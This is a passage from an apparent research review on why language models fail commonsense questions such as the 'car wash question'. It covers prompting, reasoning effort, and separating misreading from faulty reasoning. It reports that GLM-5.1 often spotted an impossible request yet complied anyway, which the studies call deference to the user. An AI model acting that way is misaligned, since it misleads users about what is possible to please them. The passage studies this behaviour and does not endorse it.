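Written reasoning should help if it makes a model return to the goal. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 never answered the car wash question correctly without special instructions. When a prompt made it describe the situation and state the task before choosing an action, it was right in 85% of 20 trials. Facts about the car and where it was parked, given alone, raised accuracy from 0% to only 30%. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that Claude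 Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in all 100 trials when given the same instructions on their own, but in at most 30% of trials when they were inside a long system prompt.

Neither study included a version in which walking was the right answer, so the instructions may have made the models favour driving in general. On Li and colleagues' paired questions, telling four models to think step by step changed S by no more than about 0.01. Asking DeepSeek R1 to imagine that the most important object or place was unavailable lowered its score from 0.84 to 0.53, because it then applied constraints that did not exist.

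More reasoning has a clearer benefit when the instructions are explicit. Kelly and colleagues tested models on sets of four versions of the same question, and a model passed a set only if it answered every version correctly four times. On mathematical and rule-based tasks, Gemini 4 Carbon passed 55.1% of the sets with low reasoning effort and 97.5% with high effort. About a third of these sets test whether a model follows strict instructions, such as a required format. The rest involve arithmetic, sorting and similar tasks, so the result does not show how much of the gain comes from following instructions better.

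A model can also reason its way to the right conclusion and still give a wrong answer. Kelly and colleagues found 132 combinations of question and model, nearly all with small models, in which the model made a mistake in a simple text procedure. In 42 of them, the response derived the correct result and then gave a different final answer, so these were not errors of interpretation.

### Telling misreading from bad reasoning

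The objection applies more widely, since a failure that researchers call misreading may be a failure of reasoning. In the car wash question, the need to move the car is unstated, so a reader has to infer it from the goal. That inference is an elaboration in VanLehn's sense, so it could count as either understanding or search. Some experiments can still narrow down what went wrong.

Researchers can state the missing fact and see whether the answer improves. Li and colleagues added a relevant clause, such as "the couch is far too heavy to carry", to one version of a question and an irrelevant clause of similar length to another. The relevant clause raised the share of correct answers by 16 percentage points more than the irrelevant one for Llama 4 Scout, 12 points more for GPT-OSS-120B, and at most 7 points more for the stronger models. Llama 4 Scout could evidently use the fact in some cases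 where it had failed to supply it on its own.

Researchers can also ask about the missing fact separately. For *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 requests that are impossible to fulfil, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and added numbers that suggest a calculation. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, rejecting the false premise in 54.8% of cases, compared with 45.5% for GPT-5.5. These rates do not reflect everyday use, because the researchers selected requests that a strong model had failed. Models accepted the false premise more often when a request contained more irrelevant numbers.

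In 44% of its responses, GLM-5.1 identified the problem but complied anyway. Wu and colleagues took such cases from four models and asked about the underlying fact without the task. More than 90% of the answers were correct. Since the models could supply the relevant fact and had already identified the problem, these failures are better described as deference to the user than as misreading.

The most direct test compares how a model does on the same problem when it must extract the problem from documents and when it doesn't have to. *EnigmaForge* (Eisner, 2026) generates logic puzzles and hides them in letters, receipts and logbooks. A model receives the documents with the question stated, the documents with no question, or a formal version of the puzzle. A model that solves the formal version but fails with the documents has difficulty extracting the problem, while one that fails both also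 has trouble solving it.

Most of the 25 models did worse without a stated question, usually by 9 to 37 points, but they recovered most of the hidden facts with or without it. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.92 out of 1 for the facts across all versions, and leaving out the question lowered this by only 2.5 points. But it completed just 22% of the tasks without a stated question, compared with 80% for GPT-6 Astra. To complete a task, a model must get every fact right and choose the correct action from them, so a single small error means failure. Eisner concludes that most models now have difficulty turning what they have found into the right decision.
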